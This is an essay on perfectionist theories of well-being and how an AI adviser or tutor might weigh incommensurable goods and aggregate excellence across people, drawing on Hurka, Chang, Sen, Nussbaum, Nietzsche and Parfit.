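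An AI that took the theory literally could go badly wrong. Von Kriegstein asks what we would do if we found out that discriminating against outsiders is a central human capacity. He suspects that few people would conclude that such discrimination is good in itself, and that most would sooner doubt the theory. An AI that derived what is good from central human capacities would conclude that the discrimination is good. If it rejected that conclusion because it had learned from human writing what people find admirable, it would be choosing what counts as excellence by a learned judgement that nobody had specified.

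A designer who wants the reasoning to be visible could give the AI examples of excellence with reasons for each, and have it treat any new excellence it derives as a suggestion for people to examine. This is less systematic than the derivation was meant to be, but people would see a strange addition before the AI started to encourage it.

### People who lack a favoured capacity

Infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities can't reason about what to do, so either they aren't human or rationality isn't essential to being human. Gilabert reports that Hurka replies by recognising additional norms for "almost-human" individuals, who share some of our features and to whom we can extend some of the same responses. Gilabert says this label "leaves an awful taste in the mouth" and considers this extra step unnecessary.

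Gilabert's alternative is a disjunctive list of capacities, such as self-determination, theoretical knowledge, empathy, social cooperation and sentience, which doesn't assume that everyone has all of them. What is good for a person depends on which ones she has. If a woman can't plan her week but enjoys music and recognises her sister, her good lies partly in music and her sister's company, whether or not she meets a definition of the human. Gilabert also treats the list as open to revision. If someone's well-being can't be explained by the list, that is a reason to look for a capacity missing from it.

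This seems to me the strongest answer available, though it requires the AI to judge what each person is capable of. If a communication aid assumes that the woman can't choose between two pieces of music, it may never offer her the choice, and she would have no chance to prove it wrong. With infants, the AI also has to judge what they could become capable of, because most of the capacities that matter for them have yet to develop.

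### Treating people as valuers

Dorsey escapes his own dilemma by proposing that we flourish as valuers, meaning beings who value things for their own sake, rather than as human beings. He thinks it is arbitrary for membership in the human species to determine what is good for someone, partly because of an imagined case in which Neanderthals had survived and lived among us. He also rejects David Brink's proposal, drawn from T. H. Green, that we flourish as responsible agents who deliberate about their desires. He argues that the capacity to deliberate this way explains why we can hold people responsible, but not why some things are good *for* them.

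On Dorsey's account, to flourish as a valuer, a person needs values that cohere with each other, and the things she values have to come about. Her values may also need to be appropriate, which would exclude valuing the suffering of children, though Dorsey takes no position on whether there are facts about which values are appropriate. Farming is then good only for people who value it, and Bertie's afternoon is good for him because he values it highly, so the account avoids both halves of the dilemma.

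This view comes close to the theory that a good life consists in getting what one values. Dorsey says that valuing something is more than desiring it, but that separates him only from desire theorists, since other philosophers already base well-being on values. He also holds that the good for a person is flourishing as a valuer, rather than the valued things themselves, but this changes the explanation and would rarely change an AI's advice. His requirement that the values be appropriate could change the advice, but someone would first have to work out which values are appropriate, and the result would be much like the list he was trying to avoid. *Perfectionist Preferentism* (2022) similarly brings the two theories together, modifying perfectionism and the preference theory to meet each other's objections until they apply to exactly the same cases.

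Dorsey's account also allows someone else to bring about what a person values. If Dorsey values hearing the last movement of Beethoven's Ninth and doesn't mind how, he flourishes just as much when his spouse puts on the record as when he goes to a concert. An AI could therefore do nearly everything for a person who didn't mind. On this account, the contented man whose assistant has taken over his reading, his plans and his friendships would lack nothing, provided that his values were coherent and appropriate. But his case was the strongest one for a perfectionist target, so a designer who adopts Dorsey's view to avoid the dilemma may lose the main reason for wanting perfectionism.

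### Opportunity, development and exercise

Whatever is on the list, an AI could give people the opportunity for it, help them develop the capacity, or get them to exercise it. For example, a woman who lives near a pool and can afford lessons has the opportunity to learn to swim. She develops the ability by taking lessons and exercises it when she swims. An assistant might find her a course, coach her through it, or remind her to go swimming. Perfectionists usually speak of "development and exercise" together, but someone who learned to swim at ten and hasn't swum since has developed the ability without continuing to exercise it.

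Amartya Sen's capability approach, a framework for judging social justice, distinguishes functionings, the things people do and are, from capabilities, their real opportunities to achieve them. It gives priority to capabilities. *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* (Jansson, 2016) recounts the example of a fasting man and a starving man, who both go without food, though only the fasting man could choose to eat. An AI that aimed at nourishment would try to get both men to eat, while one that aimed at capability would find food for the starving man and leave the fasting man alone.

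The retired man who has his assistant write to his granddaughter already has the opportunity to write, so a capability target gives the AI no reason to press him to write the letters himself. But if his ability fades from disuse, he will lose any real opportunity to write well, and the AI would then have a reason to care whether he practices. Similarly, children will lack many opportunities as adults unless someone develops their abilities first.

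Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach alongside Sen, lists ten central capabilities that every citizen should have up to a threshold and be free to use or not. They include bodily integrity and being able to laugh and play, which would make room for Bertie. She defends the list as open to change and as the object of an overlapping consensus across cultures. Sen rejects "one predetermined canonical list of capabilities, chosen by a theorist" without public discussion, though he doesn't object to lists as such. He wants citizens to work out what they have reason to value by examining their views in dialogue with others. Nussbaum's side answers that a procedure without content gives no guidance, and that a majority could use it to suppress what a minority values.

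Jansson argues that Sen is unintentionally a perfectionist. Sen proposes critical reflection as the remedy for adaptive preferences, such as those of a woman who dismisses education in a society that forbids it to her. But he assumes that reflection is valuable before any dialogue has taken place. Jansson concludes that Sen treats personal autonomy as good for people whether or not they want it, which disfavours those who would rather take their values from religion, tradition or family.

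Jansson shows that Sen's procedure isn't neutral, but whether it is perfectionist depends on why Sen wants people to reflect. He could want it because people who never look beyond their own position overlook injustices to others, which doesn't imply that reflective people have better lives. Developers who let users define flourishing through discussion face the same question. If their assistant keeps asking a woman to examine the advice she takes from her grandmother, they should be able to say whether this is for her own good or for someone else's.

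### The same three lives

The table sets out what an AI would probably encourage and discourage in three people's lives if it followed each list alone. The first is a postman who spends his free afternoons playing simple card games by himself, enjoys them, and does not want anything harder. The second is a mathematician who works every waking hour on a proof, has lost touch with her friends, is in poor health, and does not want to live differently. The third is the woman with a severe cognitive disability who takes pleasure in music and in her sister's visits.

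| List | Postman | Mathematician | Woman with a disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle: wisdom and the virtues | Encourage study and a part in community life; accept cards only as rest | Encourage the proof; discourage excess and the neglect of friends | Little guidance, because the list presupposes reasoning |
| Hurka in 1993: physical perfection, knowledge and achievement | Encourage sport, learning and harder projects; discourage long afternoons of cards | Encourage the proof; discourage the neglect of her health | Encourage physical health; rely on additional norms for the rest |
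| Named goods: knowledge, achievement, friendship and aesthetic appreciation | Encourage company and something to learn; discourage so much time alone | Encourage the proof; discourage the loss of her friends | Encourage music and her sister's visits |
| Gilabert: the valuable capacities that each person has | Encourage the capacities he leaves unused, perhaps counting his pleasure too | Encourage the proof; discourage the neglect of her other capacities | Encourage music, visits and any choices she can make; discourage carers from choosing everything for her |
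| Dorsey: flourishing as a valuer | Encourage the cards; discourage only what conflicts with his values | Help with the proof, or supply it if she doesn't mind who finds it; discourage distractions | Encourage music and visits if she values them; otherwise the account doesn't apply |
| Nussbaum: central capabilities up to a threshold | Make sure he has other options; discourage nothing he freely chooses | Make sure she could rest and see friends; leave the choice to her | Secure music, company and play, with support; discourage arrangements that cut her off from them |

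The lists agree most about the mathematician, since nearly all of them give the AI a reason to support her work on the proof. But several also give it a reason to get her to spend less time working, and those lists don't specify how to weigh the proof against her friendships or her health.

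## Comparing excellences that share no common scale

There may be no common scale for comparing the mathematician's proof with her friendships. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* also describes looser uses of the word. James Griffin, for example, applied it to cases where even the smallest amount of one good outranks any amount of another. A designer who ranked knowledge and friendship this way would have a harsh but complete ranking, which an AI could follow without difficulty.

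### The small-improvement argument

Joseph Raz compares a successful career as a lawyer with a successful career as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to one would tip the balance, so a legal career with slightly nicer colleagues would be better than the musical career. That seems wrong. Put generally:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is slightly better than A.
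3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equal, A+ would have to be better than B. So they are not equal.

The argument concerns whole options, so it does not rule out trading off knowledge against friendship. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that options can be easy to rank even when the goods they contain differ in kind. For example, a life with plenty of both knowledge and friendship is better than a life with little of either.

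Raz concluded that such options cannot be compared. Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that they can, because two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. To compare the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, she uses a row of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that final sculptor. Chang thinks that one small step along the row can't make two artists incomparable if they were comparable before, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Critics have asked whether this is the paradox of the heap, in which a series of seemingly harmless steps leads to a false conclusion.

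Other philosophers deny that the argument shows anything unusual about value. The epistemic reply is that one career is better, or they are equal, and we don't know which. Wang answers with Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if he could predict exactly what each choice would achieve, he would still find it hard. But a defender of the epistemic reply can say that the student would still not know how much each consequence matters. John Broome holds instead that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so that one of the three ordinary relations (better, worse or equal) holds but it is indeterminate which.

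An AI that averages the plausible weightings is responding sensibly to uncertainty if a correct weighting exists and we don't know it, but is making one more arbitrary choice if none exists. A designer probably can't settle whether one exists. Either way, anyone who specifies an exact exchange rate between knowledge and friendship is claiming more than anybody knows.

### What one number does

Suppose a graduate has to choose between a research post abroad and a teaching job in the town where her friends live. An AI scores the lives she would lead on knowledge and friendship. The research post, A, scores (9, 3), and the teaching job, B, scores (4, 8). A+ is the same research post with a better library, and scores (9.5, 3). To add up the scores the AI needs a weight for knowledge, *w*, which leaves 1 − *w* for friendship:

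value = *w* × knowledge + (1 − *w*) × friendship

Suppose also that every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable. The table gives the resulting values, rounded to two decimal places.

| Life | *w* = 0.40 | *w* = 0.47 | *w* = 0.50 | *w* = 0.51 | *w* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: research post (9, 3) | 5.40 | 5.82 | 6.00 | 6.06 | 6.60 |
| A+: with a better library (9.5, 3) | 5.60 | 6.06 | 6.25 | 6.32 | 6.90 |
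| B: teaching job (4, 8) | 6.40 | 6.12 | 6.00 | 5.96 | 5.60 |

A+ beats A at every weight. B beats both research posts at 0.4 and loses to both at 0.6, so neither A nor A+ is ranked against B, just as in Raz's example. At a weight of exactly 0.5, A and B are equal, and the library makes A+ better than B. A larger improvement can make the research post beat the teaching job at every reasonable weight, as it would if the post left her time to keep up more of her friendships and scored (9, 5).

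Suppose the designer fixes the weight at 0.51. The AI then recommends A+ to the graduate and to everyone else with the same options. At 0.47 it recommends B to all of them. Both weights are reasonable, but an engineer who changes one to the other changes whether a million people are advised to go abroad or stay home. A fixed weight doesn't give everyone the same life, because people whose friends are already scattered would have different scores. It reduces variety most among people in similar circumstances.

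Developers of chat assistants seldom write down a number like this. But Wang notes that when they train a model for several aims at once, they make the trade-offs while constructing the reward model. The data may not help them find the right trade-off. Someone who chose the research post may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by deliberating, and her choice looks the same in all three cases. If 55 per cent of graduates choose research, a system that learns to maximise the fitted score could recommend it to nearly all of them.

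No single utility function, which assigns one number to each option, can represent this ranking, even if it isn't a weighted sum. A+ is better than A, so it needs a higher number. B is neither better nor worse than A, so it must have the same number as A, and by the same reasoning the same number as A+. A and A+ would then have the same number, which is a contradiction. *Why Not Subagents?* gives this proof with pizza toppings. A set of utility functions, one for each reasonable weight, can represent the ranking if "better" means higher on all of them.

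### Choosing without a complete ranking

Amartya Sen distinguishes two standards for a justified choice. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. None of the graduate's three options is optimal, but A+ and B are both maximal. A is not, because A+ is better. An AI that recommends only maximal options can therefore still advise her to turn down A, the post with the poor library, if she can have A+.

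Engineers often use a weaker filter called Pareto optimality, which removes an option only if another does at least as well on every good and better on at least one. This filter keeps too many options. For example, a life that scores (5, 4) passes because it has more friendship than A and more knowledge than B, even though it ranks below both at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Wang argues more generally that Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones or from ties.

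An old objection to choosing this way is that a series of seemingly permissible swaps can leave the graduate worse off. Suppose she accepts A+. She has no preference between it and the teaching job, B, so she swaps. The university then offers her the original post, A, and she swaps again because she has no preference between A and B either. She now has A when she could have kept A+. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump because someone could charge her to get back what she gave up.

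Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, answers that she needs only a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up A+, she refuses A. This policy never makes her act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer A to B, and it protects her as long as she knows which offers are coming and can plan ahead. Petersen (2023) formalized this kind of reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount.

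Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, rejects the idea that past refusals should count. By the time the chooser is deciding between B and A, the better post is gone, and letting it guide her would be reasoning from a sunk cost. Her mistake must then be the first swap, which could leave her worse off and could not leave her with anything she prefers. But Gustafsson constructs a longer series of offers in which avoiding such risks makes her pay at the start for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences.

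Gustafsson's argument concerns what rationality requires, but a designer needs to know whether an AI can follow Thornley's policy, and nothing in the argument prevents that. The AI would have to remember what the graduate turned down, so an assistant with no memory of earlier conversations could still lead her round the circle. It should also apply the policy to its own recommendations, not to her choices. Broome allows that a person may repudiate an earlier choice, and an AI that held her to her past choices would treat every change of mind as an error.

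### Hurka's well-rounded life

So far the weight has been the same however much knowledge or friendship a person already has. On the balancing view in Hurka's 1993 book, the relative worth of a little more of one good instead depends on how much of each the person has achieved. Hurka (2019) applies the same structure to pleasure and knowledge, so a little more knowledge does more good for someone who has had much more pleasure than knowledge.

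Multiplying the two scores is a simple way to get this effect, though Hurka's view doesn't depend on that formula. In the research post, where knowledge scores 9 and friendship 3, another point of knowledge adds 3 to the product and another point of friendship adds 9. In the teaching job, where knowledge scores 4 and friendship 8, another point of knowledge adds 8 and another point of friendship adds 4. The AI would therefore urge the researcher to spend more time with friends and the teacher to spend more time reading.

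Balancing also changes which lives can come first. Suppose a part-time research job near home would give the graduate a life, D, that scores (6, 5.5). With a weighted sum, either A+ or B beats D at every weight. But D has the highest product, at 33, against 32 for B and 28.5 for A+. A designer who thinks a well-rounded life like D is a good one cannot get the AI to recommend it over the other two by adjusting fixed weights.

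Hurka argues that, given what people can actually achieve, balancing usually favours moderate specialisation. This is his reply to the objection that balancing rewards dilettantes, who do a little of everything and nothing well. Trying to balance goods sometimes helps a person attain them and sometimes gets in the way. For example, a woman who gives everything to research might score (10, 1) for research and friendship. If she splits her time evenly, she might reach only (4, 4), because serious research needs long stretches of concentration. If she works hard but keeps her evenings for friends, she might reach (8, 3). Multiplying each pair gives 10, 16 and 24, so the best life available to her is fairly specialised, even though balance remains the ideal.

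This reply is convincing for people as they now are, but it depends on how hard it is to become good at several things. If AI tutors made it much quicker to reach a respectable level in a new field, people would lose less by dividing their effort, and a balancing AI would advise them to divide it more. Such an AI could also reduce variety by pulling everyone towards the same kind of life.

Balancing the goods doesn't make the lives commensurable either. A designer still has to decide how much each good counts, for instance by raising knowledge to the power *w* and friendship to the power 1 − *w* before multiplying. As *w* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the top-ranked life changes from B to D to A+. D, the well-rounded life, is therefore a reasonable choice alongside the other two, but no ranking of the three holds for every weight in this range.

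### Four ways to build the adviser

A designer could fix the weights, so that the AI always has an answer and critics can dispute the weights if they are published. Wang describes this as standard practice for self-driving cars, where engineers tune the weights on safety, comfort and progress without claiming that they are ethically correct. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Chang described a similar habit among AI designers, who adjust weights until the results look acceptable. The drawback is that the way large numbers of people live would depend on arbitrary weights.

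In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interviewer suggested to Chang that such an AI would go wrong only in hard cases. She compared the AI to well-meaning parents who have decided what their child should become. Even if none of their choices were bad, a child who always followed them would become the person they wanted and give up some of her agency. Parents differ between families, but a widely used AI could give all its users the same advice. Chang argues from the structure of value and doesn't measure how similar people's lives would become, which depends on how often they follow the AI's recommendations.

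The AI could also use the whole range of weights and act only where they all give the same result. Wang sketches such a system, with several reward models that differ slightly in their weights. The AI prefers an option if it scores highest on every model, and classifies the choice as hard if the models conflict. Wang hasn't tested whether this is feasible and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

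The ends of the range are also somewhat arbitrary. If the designer raises the lower end from 0.4 to 0.48, A+ beats B at every remaining weight. If she lowers it to 0.3, the research post that scored (9, 5) no longer beats the teaching job at every weight. But a misjudged range usually makes the AI rank too many pairs of options or too few, whereas a small change to a fixed weight can reverse its advice.

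Risk makes the results harder to defend. Caspar Hare imagines two options that depend on a coin toss. The first gives a slightly improved A on heads and a slightly improved B on tails. The second gives plain B on heads and plain A on tails. The first option has the higher expected value under every weighting, so the AI would recommend it. But whichever way the coin lands, the first option's outcome is unranked against the second's, and philosophers disagree about whether there is a reason to choose it. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) argues that incomplete preferences call for a new theory of gambles, because a standard axiom conflicts with another plausible one.

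Where the weights conflict, the AI could leave the choice to the person. Chang favours this and wants machines to recognise hard choices and hand them over. She thinks a person who commits to one of two options on a par creates a new reason in its favour. An AI might predict that the graduate would commit to teaching, but its prediction can't create that reason for her. This account of commitment is controversial, but a perfectionist designer doesn't need it. If neither A+ nor B is worse, the AI loses nothing by its own standard when it lets her decide. Steven Wall similarly thinks states should be neutral between ideals of life that reason cannot rank.

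Deferring takes time and attention. A self-driving car can't hand over every hard choice to its passenger, and Wang expects similar trouble in other work that requires fast decisions. Even when there is time, the graduate may have come to the AI because she was tired of deliberating. Chang says people can also drift into an option without committing to it. If the AI always lists research first, many may drift into research, and the order of the list would then have the same effect as the weight of 0.51.

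Finally, a designer could aim for variety across people, for example by having the AI recommend A+ to half the graduates and B to the rest. As long as it picks only from the maximal options, no one gets a worse life by the AI's own standard. But each graduate would get advice for a reason that has nothing to do with her, and she might well object if she found out. Chang's *Human in the Loop!* holds that a coin toss is never a proper way to choose between options on a par, though it would be acceptable if they were incomparable. Wang is more permissive, and thinks an arbitrary pick is fine between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona but unfitting for Sartre's student. A quota is worse than a coin toss, because once enough people have chosen teaching, the AI has a reason to talk the next graduate out of it, even if she has already committed herself.

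When an AI adviser has time to ask, the most defensible design combines parts of these. The AI uses a range of weights to rule out A, tells the graduate why, and presents A+ and B in an order that varies from person to person. It lets her decide, and picks for her only if she asks. Variety then comes from people's choices, without a quota. An AI that has to act before anyone can answer still needs a tie-breaking rule, and its designer should publish that rule as a convention, not as a discovery about which life is better.

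## Adding up excellence across people

An AI adviser can let a graduate choose between research and teaching, but her choice doesn't settle how it should divide its effort between her and everyone else. Suppose a school can afford only limited hours with an AI tutor. This term, the tutor can either raise one mathematical prodigy from 90 to 95 on a scale of excellence or raise each of twenty other pupils from 30 to 31. Excellence can seldom be scored this neatly, but the scores make it easy to see what the tutor would do under each rule for adding up excellence.

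### One prodigy or twenty pupils

The simplest rule is to add up everyone's excellence. The pupils would gain 20 points in total and the prodigy would gain 5, so the tutor should teach the pupils. As Hurka (2014) notes in *Value Theory*, classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham added up happiness, and some perfectionists have done the same with excellence. Averaging gives the same answer here because the number of pupils is fixed. If the number could change, a tutor that aimed at the highest average could also raise it by persuading the weakest pupil to drop mathematics.

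Averaging also causes problems within a single life. Many people think a career in sport or art is better if it ends near its peak, so an AI that averaged a pianist's excellence over her career might advise her to retire at sixty. Hurka finds this at least intelligible for perfectionist goods. But if the AI averaged everything good in her life, it would have to conclude that dying would be better for her than living through years below her average so far.

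Under a third rule, maximax, society should maximise the excellence of its few most excellent members. The tutor would then have to teach the prodigy even if it could help a million pupils instead.

Between the sum and maximax lies a rule that counts everyone but gives extra weight to greater excellence. Steven Wall, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this the "prioritarian" version of perfectionism. The name is confusing, because philosophers normally use it for giving extra weight to people who are *worse* off. On Wall's simple version, a life with twice the excellence has twice the value, which is just the sum again. On the complex version it has more than twice the value, because each further point counts for more the higher a person already stands. Squaring or cubing the levels has this effect:

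| Value of a person's excellence | Gain from teaching the prodigy | Gain from teaching the twenty pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Her level | 5 | 20 |
| The square of her level | 925 | 1,220 |
| The cube of her level | 128,375 | 55,820 |
| The cube, with zero set 100 points lower | 555,875 | 1,021,820 |

The pupils win with the square and the prodigy with the cube. The result changes at an exponent of about 2.25, and it is hard to see how a designer could justify choosing 2 over 3. The result also depends on where the examiners set zero. In the last row, zero is 100 points lower, so the prodigy goes from 190 to 195 and the pupils from 130 to 131. Nobody's mathematics is any different, yet the cube now favours the pupils. Giving extra weight to higher scores therefore requires a natural zero for excellence, which few tests have. A plain sum doesn't require one, as long as the number of people stays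 the same.

A designer might instead want everyone to reach a threshold, as Martha Nussbaum does for her central capabilities. If the threshold is 40 and the tutor tries to reduce the total shortfall, it should teach the pupils, because that would cut their shortfall from 200 points to 180. If it tries to get as many pupils as possible to 40, neither option helps, and it should look for pupils just below the threshold, such as those at 39.

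Hurka's 1993 book also examines a single-peak rule, which values the first achievement of a perfectionist good above any that follow. Applied across people, it would favour the prodigy most strongly if nobody had reached 95 before. The rule suits discoveries better than skills. The first proof of a theorem matters in a way the second does not, but a girl who works out the proof for herself has achieved something even if she is the thousandth. A tutor that followed this rule in all subjects would have little reason to teach anything already known.

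### Nietzsche and the best few

Nietzsche is the philosopher most often linked with maximax. Hurka (2022), in *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista*, a translation of a 2007 essay, argues that Nietzsche held this view throughout his career. Hurka coined the name as the opposite of John Rawls's maximin, the rule that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Nietzsche wrote that humanity's task is to produce great individuals, and that a healthy aristocracy accepts with a good conscience the sacrifice of countless people, reduced to slaves and instruments.

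The principle goes further than favoring the talented. Even if everyone were equally gifted, it would have society pick a few people arbitrarily and give them everything, since that would make the highest excellence as high as possible. If AI systems can themselves be excellent, those few might be machines. In the principle's plain form, once the prodigy has gone as far as she can, it makes no difference whether the pupils learn anything. A milder "lexical" form turns to the next-best people once nothing more can be done for the best, but Hurka thinks the plain form fits Nietzsche better.

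Other readers resist this. Walter Kaufmann thought Nietzsche gave most lives a value of zero, so adding them up came to nothing. Hurka answers that the aristocracy *reduces* people to incomplete beings, which denies them some perfection they could have had. James Conant proposes that great individuals matter as examples who inspire everyone to live better. Hurka objects that Conant cuts a key quotation short, just before Nietzsche tells the reader not to live for the good of the majority. Rutherford (2018), in *Nietzsche as perfectionist*, argues that the texts don't support Hurka's own reading, because the noble person's ideal is individual and she can't share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy* (2004) presents Nietzsche as a kind of consequentialist perfectionist, but also as an anti-realist who would not have offered his ideal as a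 fact about value.

A designer needn't settle what Nietzsche meant, but two of these readings affect how an AI could use his ideas. If Rutherford is right, Nietzsche offers no common goal for an AI to maximise. Conant's point about inspiration holds whether or not Nietzsche made it. If the prodigy's success led each pupil to gain a point, teaching her would produce the larger sum, 25 against 20. Someone can therefore back the best without accepting maximax.

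Hurka finds maximax disturbing but not absurd. Nobody thinks society should maximise the happiness of its happiest members, but the same idea about excellence has some appeal. An AI that learned about excellence from human writing could easily pick up this idea, because histories of music and science are mostly about the best composers and scientists.

### Elitism and the replies to it

Rawls objects to making a principle of perfection the basis of a society's institutions. He imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own talents, tastes or religion. Someone in that position can't tell whether she will be the prodigy or one of the pupils, or whether she will care about mathematics. She would not agree to a principle that might take away some of her freedom for an excellence she may not value. Rawls lets people pursue excellence together in free associations,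 but not by restricting the equal liberty of others. His objection rests on a conviction he states at the start of *A Theory of Justice*, that justice gives each person an inviolability that even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override.

The argument is strong against Nietzsche's aristocracy and against any AI that would coerce people for the sake of excellence. It is weaker against the tutor, which doesn't take away anyone's liberty by spending its term with the prodigy.

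Thomas Nagel thinks that creating and preserving what is best matters as much as spreading what is merely good enough, and that society must use natural inequalities to do it, through specialisation and different levels of education. He holds that no egalitarianism can be right if it would let haute cuisine, haute couture and exquisite houses disappear because not everyone can have them. Critics may answer that enough of the merely good should outweigh a little of the best. But Nagel's examples don't require giving extra weight to excellent people, since a few dozen restaurants can keep haute cuisine alive. An AI that protected each *kind* of excellence from dying out would respect Nagel's point, and it could still teach the twenty pupils as long as enough people elsewhere were doing advanced mathematics.

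Perfectionists can also deny that their view leads to great inequality. Wall describes four ways to do this, and each depends on something different.

Spinoza held that the most important goods, such as understanding, are non-competitive, so that one person's gain doesn't impede another's and may help it. One student's understanding of a proof doesn't keep others from understanding it, but an hour of the tutor's time spent on one student isn't available to another. If AI tutoring became cheap enough, the school wouldn't have to choose, and Spinoza's reply would be much stronger, though people would still compete for places in an orchestra.

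If T. H. Green was right that inequality holds back the rich as well as the poor, the prodigy too loses by having no equals to argue with. This may be true of some excellences, but solitary mathematicians have done great work, so a designer would need evidence for each one.

The third reply is to give every point the same weight, so that going from 9 to 10 counts as much as going from 99 to 100, and to claim that great inequality is unlikely to produce the highest total. This weighting is just a plain sum, so the reply avoids favouring great inequality only if that factual claim is true. In the school example, the sum favours the pupils because there are twenty of them. With only four, it would favour the prodigy by 5 to 4.

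Finally, a perfectionist can concede that her theory leans towards inequality and let other moral principles limit it. This is the most dependable reply for an AI because it doesn't rely on guesses about how talent and tutoring interact, but the designer must then accept that excellence is only part of what the AI should care about.

### When the number of people can change

The tutor's choice doesn't affect how many people exist, but an AI's advice to a government on family policy could. Adding up excellence then leads to what Parfit (1986) calls the Repugnant Conclusion. His *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* compares ten billion people who have wonderful lives with a vastly larger population whose lives are barely worth living, with nothing bad in them and little good besides muzak and potatoes. If only the total matters, a large enough second population is better. Hurka argued in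 1993 that this conclusion is even more repellent for perfectionist values than for others.

Averaging avoids this problem but has another. In *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, Sider (1991) recounts a case in which Adam and Eve, each at level 100, could create a hundred people at level 99. An averaging AI would advise them not to, although all hundred would have excellent lives and Adam and Eve would lose nothing.

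Parfit also shows that rejecting the sum is not enough to avoid the problem. If the ten billion all become better off, and a great many people are added whose lives are good but less so, it is hard to call that a change for the worse. The best-off can then lose a little so that an equal number of the worse-off gain far more, and this can be repeated until everyone is equally well off. If the whole process is repeated often enough, everyone is left with muzak and potatoes.

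Parfit's answer is to care about the best things in life. He suggests that if one step of redistribution means that Mozart's music disappears, the step may be a change for the worse even though it brings people a great net benefit. He distinguishes this from the elitist view that the condition of the best-off people matters most, which he considers monstrous. An AI that followed Parfit would protect the music whether or not the best-off were the ones who heard it.

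To block the Repugnant Conclusion, the best things must outweigh *any* amount of lesser things. This is hard to defend because quality declines in small steps: Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, somebody else is nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak. As Wall puts it, viewing a Picasso may be better than viewing a Braque without being infinitely better. Giving the best things a large but finite weight only raises the number of lesser lives needed to outweigh them. If a life's value is the cube of its level of excellence, a life at level 100 is worth a million lives at level 1, so slightly more than ten quadrillion drab lives would still outweigh ten billion superb ones. Parfit admitted that his view sometimes seemed crazy to him.

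In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) returned to the problem with an idea close to Chang's parity. He applied it to pairs of populations where one is much larger but has a slightly lower quality of life. In a long chain of such pairs, the first population can then be better than the last, even though no single step makes things worse.

To make this work, Parfit has to deny that it would be better for everyone to be at level 99 than for one group to be at level 101 and a million times as many people at level 95. Moving everyone to 99 would give a million people four points for each person who lost two. He concedes that the denial isn't plausible in itself but finds the Repugnant Conclusion harder to believe. An AI that reasoned like this might refuse to rank small losses for one prodigy against larger gains for a million pupils, and it would need another rule to decide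 whom to teach.

Protecting the best things does not keep lives good either. Venkatesh (2020), in *Repugnance and Perfection*, imagines a population with all the art and friendship of the ten billion, but also with a chronic pain that leaves each life barely worth living. Venkatesh concludes that perfectionism gives us a reason to reject only the stronger claim that a large enough population would be better no matter what kind of barely good lives its members had. *Perfectionism and the Repugnant Conclusion* reaches a related result and proposes adding a claim about how to weigh bad things against good ones. Without such a claim, an AI that aimed only at excellence would have no reason to object to the pain as long as people kept working and playing through it.

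Hurka's own solution, in *Value and population size* (1983), is to let each additional life add less value as the population grows. His rule works like a sum for small populations and like an average for large ones, so it avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and the trouble with Adam and Eve. But it still implies that adding someone with a good life can make the world worse if that life is below average. As Sider explains, critics object that whether it is right to create a hermit who never meets anybody would then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

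Sider constructs a rule that avoids this. It ranks people from best to worst, counts the first person's level in full, divides the second's by a number *r* slightly above 1, the third's by *r*², and so on. Adding a good life then always helps, but the total for lives at any one level can never pass a fixed limit. Sider does not endorse the rule, partly because it has extreme results for distribution. If *r* is 1.001, for example, a point gained by the ten-thousandth-best person counts for about 1/22,000 as much as a point gained by the best. In a country of millions, a designer who adopted this rule to handle population size would end up with something very close to maximax.

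### Whether the AI must maximise

All these rules rank outcomes, but a designer can accept a ranking without having the AI always bring about the top-ranked outcome. Parfit compares two worlds. In the first, a few people live superbly and a million times as many live at level 1. In the second, everyone lives at level 2, with no art, science or deep friendship. He thinks the first world is better, but allows that we might still be obliged to bring about the second, because it would give the same number of people more well-being, distributed more equally. A developer who trains an AI simply to produce the best outcome rules out this view.

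Maximising also permits sacrificing some people for others. The table gives an example of what each rule would permit, using the same prodigy and pupils.

| Rule | A sacrifice it would allow |
|---|---|
| Sum | Let the prodigy fall from 90 to 71 to raise twenty pupils from 30 to 31 |
| Square | Reduce one pupil from 30 to 0 to raise the prodigy from 90 to 95 |
| Cube | Reduce four pupils from 30 to 0 to raise the prodigy from 90 to 95 |
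| Maximax | Reduce all twenty pupils to 0 for any gain to the prodigy |
| Threshold of 40, with the smallest total shortfall | Let the prodigy fall from 90 to 40 for any gain to the pupils |
| Any of these, limited by a right not to lose abilities one already has | None of the above, though the AI may leave people untaught |

The square is the most misleading of these. Under it, the tutor should teach the twenty pupils, but one of them could still lose everything for the prodigy's five points. Wall notes in defence of pure maximising that the people it sacrifices at least contribute to a goal they should share, if they are perfectionists of this kind, but that is little comfort to a pupil who isn't one.

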